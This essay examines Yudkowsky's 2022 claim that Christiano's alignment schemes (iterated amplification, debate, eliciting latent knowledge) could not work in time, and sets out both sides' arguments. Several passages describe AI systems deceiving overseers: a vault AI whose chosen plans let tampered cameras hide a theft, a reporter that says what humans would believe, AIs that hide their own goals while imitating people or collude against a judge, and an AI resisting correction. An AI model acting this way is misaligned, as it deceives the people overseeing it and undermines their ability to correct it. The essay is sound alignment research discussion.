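# Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that Christiano's alignment schemes could not work in time

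## What Yudkowsky wrote and what he was referring to

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has warned since the early 2000s that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about that danger takes place. In the second paragraph he dismissed a fellow researcher's work, writing that "Paul Christiano's incredibly complicated schemes have no chance of working in real life before ..."

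The schemes are proposals for solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The problem matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If such a system pursued a different goal, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thinks the likely result is human extinction, so he means "destroys the world" almost literally.

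### The people and organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI wrote in a 2024 strategy update that its founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It worked on the mathematical foundations of rational agents from 2013 and on a programme with more engineering from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed" and that the institute was looking for a new plan, which it was still doing when the April post appeared.

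Christiano took a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to *Paul Christiano*, his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. In April 2021, in *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) said he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit. ARC's recruitment notice from early 2022, *ARC is hiring!*, lists only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and a plan to hire one or two more. They wanted alignment strategies that would keep working however large machine-learning systems became, and their method was to propose an algorithm and then look for a counterexample.

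Yudkowsky did not say which schemes he had in mind. The natural candidates are iterated amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an earlier AI, and ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

In April 2022, DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It merged with Google's other main AI group a year later. Yudkowsky cast DeepMind as the destroyer of the world. It was building large models such as Chinchilla and Flamingo, but it also employed researchers to work on alignment, the same problem Christiano was working on. Six weeks after the post, DeepMind advertised jobs on two alignment teams. One team was working towards debate, a training method in which two AI agents argue over an answer, each trying to expose the other's errors, and a human judges between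 them. In the advertisement, DeepMind also listed "eliciting latent knowledge", a term of Christiano's, among the ways of getting a model to show its real reasoning.

### The sentence in its paragraph

Just before the sentence about Christiano, Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had not solved AGI alignment either. Soares had said the same thing less bluntly sixteen months earlier. Just after the sentence about Christiano, Yudkowsky discussed Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Yudkowsky wrote that, at the current rate of progress, Olah's work would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a very speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know what to do about the warning, he wrote, and the project would continue.

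In the paragraph, Yudkowsky is therefore surveying the field's efforts, and he lists his own institute first among the failures. He does not judge Christiano more harshly than the others. He had made the same point more kindly in September 2021, in a group chat that MIRI later released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. There he said that Christiano was trying to have real foundational ideas and that "they're all wrong", but also that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have such ideas at all, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". The 2022 sentence repeats the criticism of Christiano without the praise. In the same chat, Yudkowsky said that Olah would get far too little done far too late, but that he was still exceptional in the field for working on a path to anything important.

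"DeepMind" in the sentence stands for whichever project is first to build AI that destroys the world. In the spring of 2022, DeepMind was a reasonable guess. Later in the post, Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of Facebook's parent company Meta, would destroy the world about a year later instead. He did not name OpenAI in the post. Scoring the sentence on whether DeepMind stayed in the lead would test a detail that Yudkowsky treated as replaceable.

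### Two claims in one sentence

Yudkowsky combines two claims in this sentence. The first is that Christiano's schemes are too complicated to work in "real life", whatever merit they have on paper. The second is that even if they could be made to work, somebody will build a lethal AGI first.

Yudkowsky's sentence amounts to saying that Christiano's schemes have almost no chance of becoming good enough to align an AGI before somebody builds one that kills everyone unless such a method is ready. This would be true if the schemes can never work, and also if they can work but would be ready too late. Somebody who wants to show that he was wrong has to establish both that the schemes can work and that they can work soon enough, while somebody who defends him only has to show that one of these is false. That makes the claim easier to defend than it looks, but also less informative, because a person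 can agree with it while thinking that Christiano's ideas are basically sound.

Yudkowsky seems to have claimed both that Christiano's schemes were flawed in themselves and that they could not work in time. His wording does not settle which mattered more to him. Read strictly, "before DeepMind destroys the world" qualifies everything before it, which leaves open whether the schemes could work given another fifty years. But "incredibly complicated" criticizes the schemes themselves, and his September 2021 remark that Christiano's ideas were all wrong had nothing to do with deadlines.

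The sentence also presupposes that D is a real date and not a remote possibility. Someone who thinks ordinary engineering will produce a tolerably safe AGI can reject the sentence without having any opinion of Christiano's proposals.

Yudkowsky gave no date and no argument. He hinted at timing at the end of the post, where he mocked "very serious people" who say that AGI is thirty years away and that this is plenty of time. Soares, not Yudkowsky, gave a more definite figure at the start of the September 2021 discussion, putting the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. That estimate is compatible with a lethal system in 2025 or in 2060, and the claim that Christiano's schemes could not work in time means something very different in each case.

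Yudkowsky had spent much of the preceding winter debating other researchers, including Christiano, and MIRI published the debates over several months. The last of these, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), was with Rohin Shah of DeepMind and came out on 2 March, a month before the post. Readers who had followed the series knew roughly why Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's schemes, but the sentence itself gave no reasons.

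### Dignity as a unit

Yudkowsky argued in the post that humanity is very unlikely to survive AGI and that people working on the problem should stop judging themselves by whether they succeed. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", or at least with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. He defined dignity as whatever raises humanity's log odds of survival, which is nearly the opposite of the acceptance of death that the phrase usually suggests.

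The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, doubling the odds adds exactly one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1:999 to 2:998, which almost doubles them and so adds about one bit. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1, which also adds about one bit, though it adds 170 times as many percentage points. Yudkowsky joked that the first kind of project doubles humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", after rounding, and still adds one bit. Getting from 0.1% to even odds takes about ten bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity would therefore add up to survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

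A participant in the online debates around the post gave a simple model that offers a reason to use log odds as the unit. In the model, alignment gets solved if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold T, and that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The probability of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m−T)/s)), and the natural log odds are (m−T)/s. Research that raises m by a given amount therefore increases the log odds equally wherever the threshold lies.

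Two people who strongly disagree about how hard alignment is can thus agree on how much a piece of work helps. In an example from the same discussion, a great research success might cut an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes are a little over one bit, but the optimist's estimate of the chance of survival rises by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by only one. This matters for the sentence about Christiano because "no chance of working" is a statement about the absolute probability. By Yudkowsky's own measure, research with no realistic prospect of saving anyone can still be worth doing, and he said this about MIRI's research.

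Maximising average log odds is a bad rule for choosing between gambles. One commenter compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin toss gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to live should take it. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so a person following the rule would turn it down. Log odds are useful for crediting contributions when every absolute probability looks hopeless, but they should not replace the probability of survival as the goal.

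### Whether it was an April Fool's joke

The post's date and its title, which announced an organisational strategy of dying, left many readers unsure how much of it Yudkowsky meant. He played on that doubt at the end of the post, where the last imagined question is whether it is all a joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate.

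A member of MIRI's staff explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, that the only jokes in the post are the title and the last answer, which pretends that the rest is a joke. Everything else states Yudkowsky's views with no more hyperbole than his posts usually contain. The sentence about Christiano is in neither the title nor the last answer, so he meant it. The staff member also warned against taking "0% probability" strictly, since Yudkowsky writes colloquially. "No chance" should likewise be read as a very small probability, not zero.

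The comment also shows how far the pessimism was Yudkowsky's own rather than MIRI policy. About a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had answered a survey and put the risk of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to represent the whole institute, but three of them leave around a one-in-three chance of survival. In a separate comment, the same member of staff said that most people working full-time on alignment were far more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

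### Reactions

The objections that drew the most attention were to the post's mood. The commenter AI_WAIFU wrote that adopting such a goal was emotionally equivalent to giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, suspected that others were similar, and thought the post's attitude would likely push people towards "ineffective doomerism". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument and kept his strategy, but wanted another name for it. In card games, a losing player who "plays to their outs" works out which unlikely draws could still win and plays for those. Commenters replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows what could still save humanity, and people who think they know may take reckless gambles.

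Neither AI_WAIFU nor Ladish disputed Yudkowsky's verdict on Christiano. The closest complaint came from a reader who told MIRI's staff that Yudkowsky seemed to expect most other approaches to fail along with MIRI's own, but hadn't followed up on what other researchers should then do, and that this had left some people feeling "hung out to dry". In September 2021, somebody had asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator, and the reply to the reader quoted his answer, which began with "I don't know."

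## Christiano's proposals and why he thought they could work

Developers usually train an AI by showing it good answers or by scoring the answers it gives. Both methods require someone who can recognise a good answer. Christiano proposed ways to train an AI on questions where nobody can. For example, a city choosing between two designs for a transit system may not learn for ten years which was better. Its planners could train an AI on something easier to measure, such as passenger satisfaction ratings, but an AI that pursues high ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate passengers into giving them.

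### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed building the missing judgement out of smaller judgements that people can make. In the transit example, a person splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of a weak AI answer these questions, and the person weighs the answers to reach a verdict. The developers then train a new AI to give that verdict on its own. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new AI, which are slightly better at every question, and so reaches better verdicts for the next AI to learn from.

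*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. The method is to train M repeatedly to imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random and is no help, so it learns the answers that the person can give alone.

In principle, people could skip the training and keep splitting questions. Each of the three smaller questions would go to another person, who would split it into three more, and so on down to questions that anyone can answer at a glance. But with ten levels below the first question, there would be 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^10 = 88,573 questions, each requiring one consultation with a person. At fifteen minutes per consultation, answering the first question would take about eleven years of full-time work, and every further level would roughly triple that.

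Training removes the need for most of these consultations. Suppose the first AI has learned to answer whatever a person can answer alone. A person with three copies of it can cover a tree one level deep, using one human consultation and three calls to the AI. Once a new AI has learned to give the same answer in a single call, a person with three copies of that one can cover two levels. After ten rounds, if nothing goes wrong, one call to the latest AI approximates all 88,573 consultations. Christiano and colleagues compared the result to "an exponentially large team" of copies of the human expert.

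The person stays involved because their judgement is the only standard for a good answer. Someone has to weigh an hour of a passenger's time against the cost of a tunnel, for example, and the AI is supposed to learn such value judgements from how the person combines the smaller answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, the AI had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about sixteen shuffles can be split into two questions about eight. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an AI trained on the correct answers, though with about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

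The experiments showed that the loop can run stably with no outside measure of success. However, a hand-written program took the place of the person, so, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the results give no evidence that people can split up realistic problems in the same way. They also give almost no evidence about alignment, since a small model that finds shortest paths has little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own.

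### What has to hold in each round

For the AI to improve, a person working with several copies of it must do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this requirement is easy to meet, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next AI still has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another. Christiano and colleagues took further support from human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite having to manage rivalries that the copies don't have.

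For the AI to stay aligned, the person and the first AI must also both be trying to help. The person and the copies must be trying to help as a group too, which doesn't follow from each of them trying to help. A copy that summarises evidence for the person can steer the verdict by what it leaves out, and a copy that sees only its own small question may not notice that its answer will do harm elsewhere. Finally, the new AI must acquire the intentions behind the answers it imitates, which isn't guaranteed, because an AI with a different goal could give exactly the same answers throughout training.

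These risks accumulate. If each round independently had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would preserve it only about 60% of the time. Christiano hoped to avoid this by aiming for an AI that is corrigible, meaning willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down, instead of one with a complete and accurate set of human values. An AI with slightly wrong values may have a reason to resist repair, but one that is slightly wrong about how to keep its operators in control may still help them find the mistake, so errors could shrink from round to round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which the person and the copies of the model also inspect the model together whenever the training target changes.

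The training step also has a safety drawback. A person can read a tree of questions and answers, but the trained AI does not keep the tree. Christiano and colleagues expected the AI to find its own shortcuts and counted this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. But with those shortcuts, nobody can check the final AI's reasoning by reading the steps that produced its training examples.

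Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. It relies on the hope that a human judge can recognise a flaw in one AI's answer once the other AI has pointed it out. The debaters break the question into smaller ones as they argue, much as in amplification, but each is trying to win rather than give independent advice.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* centers on an AI that guards a diamond. It runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that the AI can combine in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence after which the cameras show the diamond in its place.

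Some of those sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it and tamper with a camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same in both cases, so a person who chooses plans by their predicted footage can't tell which ones protect the diamond. But to predict the footage, the AI may have had to work out what happens in the room, including the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report what it worked out.

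More sensors would help for a while, but ARC objected that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might find a way around all of them, and that it would be dangerous to rely on staying ahead of a system that is searching for plans to fool its owners. The owners could also refuse to use an AI that picks plans they can't understand, but ARC worried that such AIs would be so effective that some people would use them anyway.

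A more direct approach is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People have to supply the correct answers for training, so they can only use situations simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would get all of these answers right. A "direct translator" puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two agree on the training examples because the person's belief is always correct there. When a thief has tampered with the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

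ARC stated the difference more formally in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It modelled the AI's understanding and the person's as two Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Direct translation maps the AI's hidden variables, such as where the diamond really is, onto the person's. A human simulator translates only the observations, then infers the hidden variables as the person would. ARC did not know how to obtain direct translation, and expected it to be hardest where the AI's concepts have no close human counterpart.

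In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano gave three reasons why training might favour the human simulator. People will make some mistakes in the training answers, and an AI that predicts people will reproduce those mistakes, while an honest one will be marked down for answering correctly. Even if the answers are perfect, an AI that understands the world already has a model of how people think, which training can easily repurpose. And if the AI's own concepts are complex and alien enough, learning from scratch what a person would say may be simpler than learning to translate those concepts into human terms.

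ARC's researchers treated their search for counterexamples as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The breaker's counterexample did not have to be likely, because ARC wanted strategies that work even in the worst case. No strategy in the report survived this test as a finished solution. When ARC announced the report, it described the main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. ELK was therefore an open problem rather than a scheme ready for use. If Yudkowsky had ELK in mind in April 2022, he was predicting that nobody would solve it in time.

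### What ELK was meant to add

In the same footnote, Christiano wrote that most known ways of training an AI on questions too hard for people seem to "top out" at questions that people could answer with a lot more computing power. He did not mention amplification or debate by name, but amplification fits the description because at best it produces the judgement of an enormous team of people. An AI might still know things that such a team would never work out.

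Christiano's reason to expect this was that human-style scientific reasoning, even when AIs carry it out, may be a much less efficient way of understanding the world than gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve its predictions. Developers who want the strongest AI would then use gradient descent and get a model that nobody can read. An enormous team of careful overseers could watch the SmartVault's footage and still not discover that the diamond was gone.

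A solution to ELK would give the overseers access to what the AI knows. In amplification, the person could ask the assistants what they know about a plan and rely on the answers, instead of working everything out from evidence that people can interpret. It would also address the loss of the readable tree in training, because an honest reporter could answer questions about a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. But the reporter is also a trained component, so Christiano would have reduced the problem of trusting the AI to the smaller, better-defined problem of trusting the reporter, without yet having solved it.

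### Why Christiano was less pessimistic

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, which Christiano described as "mostly stated without argument". He wrote it partly in response to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He does not appear to have answered Yudkowsky's April sentence directly, in that post or elsewhere. None of the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of his June post mentions the sentence, and none of the prominent comments on the April post is his.

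Christiano's first disagreement is about experiments. He accepted that humanity has to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time it runs an AI that could take over if misaligned, but he thought researchers could learn from failures before then. They could build small models that misbehave in the relevant ways, and they could set standards for understanding a network's internals and check whether their work meets them. He worried that companies can build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this work. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

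This argument depends on lessons from weak systems carrying over to strong ones. Christiano thought they largely could, because developers train AIs continuously as their abilities grow and don't have to make one enormous jump. Iterated amplification relies on the same idea, since each AI learns from a slightly more capable overseer. In the post, he wrote that he was most optimistic about approaches in which the training signal gets smarter along with the AI.

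He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thought an AI could suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose repairs well before it could double the speed of AI research, and that an AI capable of that doubling should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Decades' worth of alignment work might then fit into a few calendar years, which could allow the schemes to be ready in time. Christiano acknowledged that AI would also speed up the development of more dangerous AI, so this would help only if alignment research got enough of the speedup.

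It also depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was clearly overconfident that they couldn't, because in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. In the diamond example, this could fail because the plan that looks best to a human judge may be the one that deceives the judge.

Christiano's most direct challenge to verdicts like the one in the April sentence is that a flaw in today's version of a research programme shows only that today's version fails. The programme succeeds if future researchers can find any version that works, so a critic has to consider the strongest existing proposals and ask whether researchers could fix their flaws as they learn more. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky had not done this. He added that Yudkowsky readily imagines future AIs finding unexpected ways to cause trouble, but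 does not give future researchers the same credit for ingenuity. This is a good objection to the confidence of "no chance", but it doesn't show that a working version exists.

He also argued that only one of the hopes for alignment needs to come true. Three independent hopes with a 20% chance each would give a 49% chance that at least one succeeds, but this could fall to 20% if all three depended on the same lucky circumstance. Christiano's research was aimed at cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thought a lot of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases. His relative optimism is therefore only weak evidence that he expected amplification or ELK to succeed.

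Yudkowsky expected AIs that humans set against one another in a debate to cooperate against the humans. Christiano replied that debate need not rely on the AIs' incentives, because training can select for whichever AI raises the most compelling objections to another's proposals. To the worry that debaters would manipulate the judge, he answered that he expected AIs to become superhuman at research around the same time as at persuasion, and perhaps sooner, because developers would train them mainly for research.

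Amplification depends on imitation, and Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this directly in the comments on the June post. Yudkowsky wrote that training a powerful system to imitate human thought eventually produces a system that has its own goals and has worked out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is whether this happens before or after the system becomes superhuman. He thought the language models of the time suggested it would happen after, because it was easier to get them to solve problems by having them imitate human problem-solvers than the other way round. If he was right, there might be a period in which imitation is both safe and powerful enough to be useful.

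### What Christiano conceded

Christiano agreed that no current plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. When a commenter asked what the plan was, he replied that there wasn't really one that would work with acceptably high probability and hold up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of the schemes as they stood in 2022. Christiano and Yudkowsky differed about how much researchers could improve the schemes. Christiano also did not think successful projects usually start with the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted to see.

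He also agreed that people should not assume a convenient world in which alignment is easy, because they would probably guess wrongly about how it is easy. If things look doomed, he wrote, it is better to maximise the log odds of success, the measure Yudkowsky had proposed in April.

Christiano also conceded a problem with amplification's training step. He thought that an AI trained on examples of somebody trying to be nice is more likely to model whatever produced the examples than to become nice itself. This failure would break alignment between one round and the next, and it resembles the human simulator in ELK.

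Christiano agreed that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon. In the comments, he put the risk of humanity losing control of its future to AI at around 20%. He also guessed that the chance of a "singularity", a runaway transformation of the world by AI, was 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If those guesses were right, researchers had a 60% chance of at least eighteen more years to improve the schemes, and a 15% chance of less than about eight.

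## Yudkowsky's case that the schemes would fail or come too late

Yudkowsky had written most of his reasons for dismissing the schemes four years before the April 2022 post. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he laid out his objections to iterated amplification, with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs. Later in 2018 he added a long forum comment on an FAQ about Christiano's research. Both came before ELK, so they apply directly only to amplification.

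Overall, Yudkowsky complained in the essay that he couldn't find a single version of the scheme that answered every objection, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse. Yudkowsky admitted that he might have misunderstood the proposal. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them. But he thought that rival approaches faced the same difficulties, and that MIRI's work on topics such as decision theory amounted to "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

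### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Amplification builds a capable system out of many copies of a weaker one. Yudkowsky objected that the combined system need not have good intentions even if every copy does. Suppose thousands of kind people each follow rules for writing symbols on paper, and together they are running a computer program. If the program is harmful, their kindness makes no difference, because none of them understands what the program does. Yudkowsky borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person producing fluent Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word.

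Yudkowsky's test case was a group of agents that each run for one day. They start with only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. He thought the agents would either never invent it or do so by blindly running a larger program that understands calculus. In the second case, the agents' alignment would not constrain the part of the system that does the thinking.

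The one-day limit matters to Yudkowsky's case because he was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought "could do nice things". Christiano's method needs many examples of people at work, and Yudkowsky understood him to say that month-long examples would cost too much.

Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming aligned parts always make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization inside a system. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds of optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat the process. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can split thinking into small pieces, and he proposed to "actually run the experiment" on simpler tasks.

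Such an experiment could show whether people who each work for one day can together solve a problem that none of them understands. It would provide less evidence about alignment, since a hidden goal might not show in the answers. In the September 2021 group chat, Yudkowsky said he still hadn't seen a plausible explanation of how thoughts that people can check combine into trustworthy results that they can't check.

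Christiano had also offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model for amplification. AlphaGo improves by learning to predict the results of its own longer searches. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go give AlphaGo an outside standard by determining who has won, whereas amplification relies only on the judgement of the agents inside it. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

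### Training for X and nothing else

Yudkowsky next objected that it is much easier to check that a system does X than that it does X and nothing else. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can score it by how often it succeeds and how many moves it takes. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, and developers could not tell this from the score. A careful laboratory has to rule out such side effects without knowing how to measure them, work that a careless one can skip by training only for a high score.

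Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would avoid the problem, because a perfect copy of a decent person has that person's properties and no others. But imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar can't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, so its makers would have to align it before they could safely use it.

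Yudkowsky thought imperfect imitation might be enough, depending on the imperfection. He was happy with an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not with one that merely passed for human, because it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped to use a smarter AI, with access to a weaker one's reasoning, to spot harmful side effects. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which an AI would behave badly before the AI encountered them. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that he was doomed.

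"Incredibly complicated" has a fairly definite meaning here, because the parts of the scheme depend on each other. Amplification needs the two additional methods to stay safe, and both methods need the smarter overseer that amplification is supposed to provide. Christiano hoped to build them up together in small steps, so a failure in any part could spoil the others. The same would be true, though, of many engineering projects that succeed.

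### Quirks and corrigibility

In the 2018 forum comment, Yudkowsky argued that training only ever produces something close to the behaviour the developers wanted, with what he called "weird squiggles". Image classifiers already had them, since researchers could make a network mislabel an ordinary picture with tiny changes. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. A powerful AI searches for unusual plans, so it is especially likely to end up in the unusual situations where its training fails. In the 2021 chat, he made a similar argument about amplification's training step, saying that the fast new AI would sometimes depart from the slow reasoning it was supposed to reproduce.

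Christiano replied that developers can keep training the AI on the strange situations it produces. He needed the AI never to make a mistake from which people couldn't recover, but it didn't have to match human intentions exactly, so there would be room for a wide safety margin. Another commenter doubted that this could work for an AI with a job as large as preventing nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe would then be part of nearly every decision.

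Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could learn corrigibility from examples labelled by people. He thought corrigibility was probably simpler than human values as a whole, but that it conflicted with almost any effective way of thinking. He compared it to making a superintelligence believe that 51 is a prime number. Such a mind may be possible, but everything else it knows about arithmetic contradicts the belief, and training on examples of what would follow if 51 were prime is unlikely to produce it.

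In the comments on the 2018 essay, Christiano compared corrigibility to docility in animals. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing techniques. The two comparisons support opposite conclusions, though neither is much evidence about neural networks. They differ because Yudkowsky treats deference as a false belief that a more intelligent system will see through, while Christiano treats it as a temperament that can persist as intelligence increases.

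### "Weird complicated ideas about recursion"

Yudkowsky came closest to his 2022 claim in the same forum comment. He understood Christiano to be allowing about half a year of extra serial labour, meaning work whose steps must be done in order, so hiring more people doesn't speed it up much, to make the scheme stable. He didn't expect "weird complicated ideas about recursion" to succeed at the first attempt in that time. He wrote that getting such a scheme to work without falling far behind careless rivals was "just not how things work in real life, dammit".

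Yudkowsky's April 2022 sentence repeats the complaint about complexity, the phrase "in real life" and the idea of a rival finishing first. But in 2018 he also wrote that even if somebody could make the recursion work, it would take time. This left open the possibility that the recursion could work, which the "no chance" of 2022 seems to rule out.

Yudkowsky explained his distrust of recursion by saying that nobody gets an aeroplane by combining birds into a platform and then combining platforms into larger platforms. Engineers have to understand aerodynamics well enough to build one directly. Likewise, he argued, somebody who could check each small step of an AI's reasoning for alignment would already know enough to build an aligned AI. He admitted that AlphaGo is arguably recursive, though not in the way he objected to.

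Yudkowsky also cited the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. If Christiano were right about how smoothly training goes, he wrote, GANs would have more or less worked on the first try and become very stable within six months. Christiano answered that they did work on the first try, because their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had one running the night he thought of the idea. But Christiano accepted that GANs were unstable, so the example supports Yudkowsky's point about stability but not his point about the first try.

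Christiano's more important reply was that the schemes don't have to work on the first try, because developers can test them on small systems whose failures do little harm. He compared alignment to writing an encryption library, which takes a lot of work to get right but then keeps messages secure as computers get faster, if users choose longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of task at more than a third, and took Yudkowsky to be arguing that the chance is below 10%. At those limits the odds are 1:2 and 1:9, which differ by about two bits, a large disagreement but much smaller than "no chance" suggests.

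### The argument from time

In the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties such as training a system for X and nothing else would together add about two years to AGI development. In the 2021 chat, he expected the next group to build an unaligned AGI between three months and two years after the first group. If the safety work takes longer than that lead, another group will build an unaligned AGI before a careful project finishes, even if the careful project's method works.

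Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a safe AGI takes 24 months longer to build than an unsafe one. If none of the extra work can start until the laboratory can build an AGI, the safe version will be ready 18 months after the rival catches up. To finish just as the rival catches up, the laboratory would have to do 18 of the 24 months' extra work in advance. In general, a scheme is ready in time only if A − P < L, where A is the extra time that safety takes, P is the part of it done in advance, and L is the lead.

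Extra computation can cause the same problem. If a safe method needs ten times as much computing power, a three-month training run takes 30 months on the same machines. Christiano accepted this part of the argument and wrote in 2018 that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". He was stricter than Yudkowsky, who was willing to consider a slowdown of about twenty times.

They disagreed mainly about P. Christiano wanted to improve alignment methods alongside AI itself, so that little work would remain at the end. Yudkowsky expected many of the worst problems to appear only once AIs were dangerous, which would leave most of the work until then. He didn't explain how he arrived at two years. He was sometimes far more pessimistic. When a participant in the 2021 chat suggested using AI only to automate work that people can check, he answered that this approach would still need fifty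 years of ordinary research when the world ended.

Laboratories can lengthen the lead by keeping their discoveries secret, and Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep secrets without harming their careers. But he thought the lead would run out when the technology reached somebody unwilling to wait. He expected DeepMind to get there first, another group about a year later, and Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies to start getting it after about two years. He added that even a miraculous breakthrough in alignment would take some minimum time to put into practice.

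### The discount for optimism

The April 2022 post also gives a general rule about plans. Yudkowsky wrote that if a plan in a complicated and untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, it has a 0% chance in real life. A plan that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance. He said plans that merely "might" work have "essentially no chance of working in real life", almost exactly the words he used about Christiano's schemes. He may therefore have been applying this rule to Christiano's schemes. If so, he could have thought they looked fairly promising on paper.

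There are good reasons to discount people's confidence in their own plans somewhat. People tend to overrate those plans, and surprises in a difficult project usually make it harder. Yudkowsky's example was that someone who is wrong about rocketry seldom finds that the rocket flies perfectly on half the fuel. In alignment, there is also only a narrow range of successful outcomes, and an intelligent system may be working against the plan.

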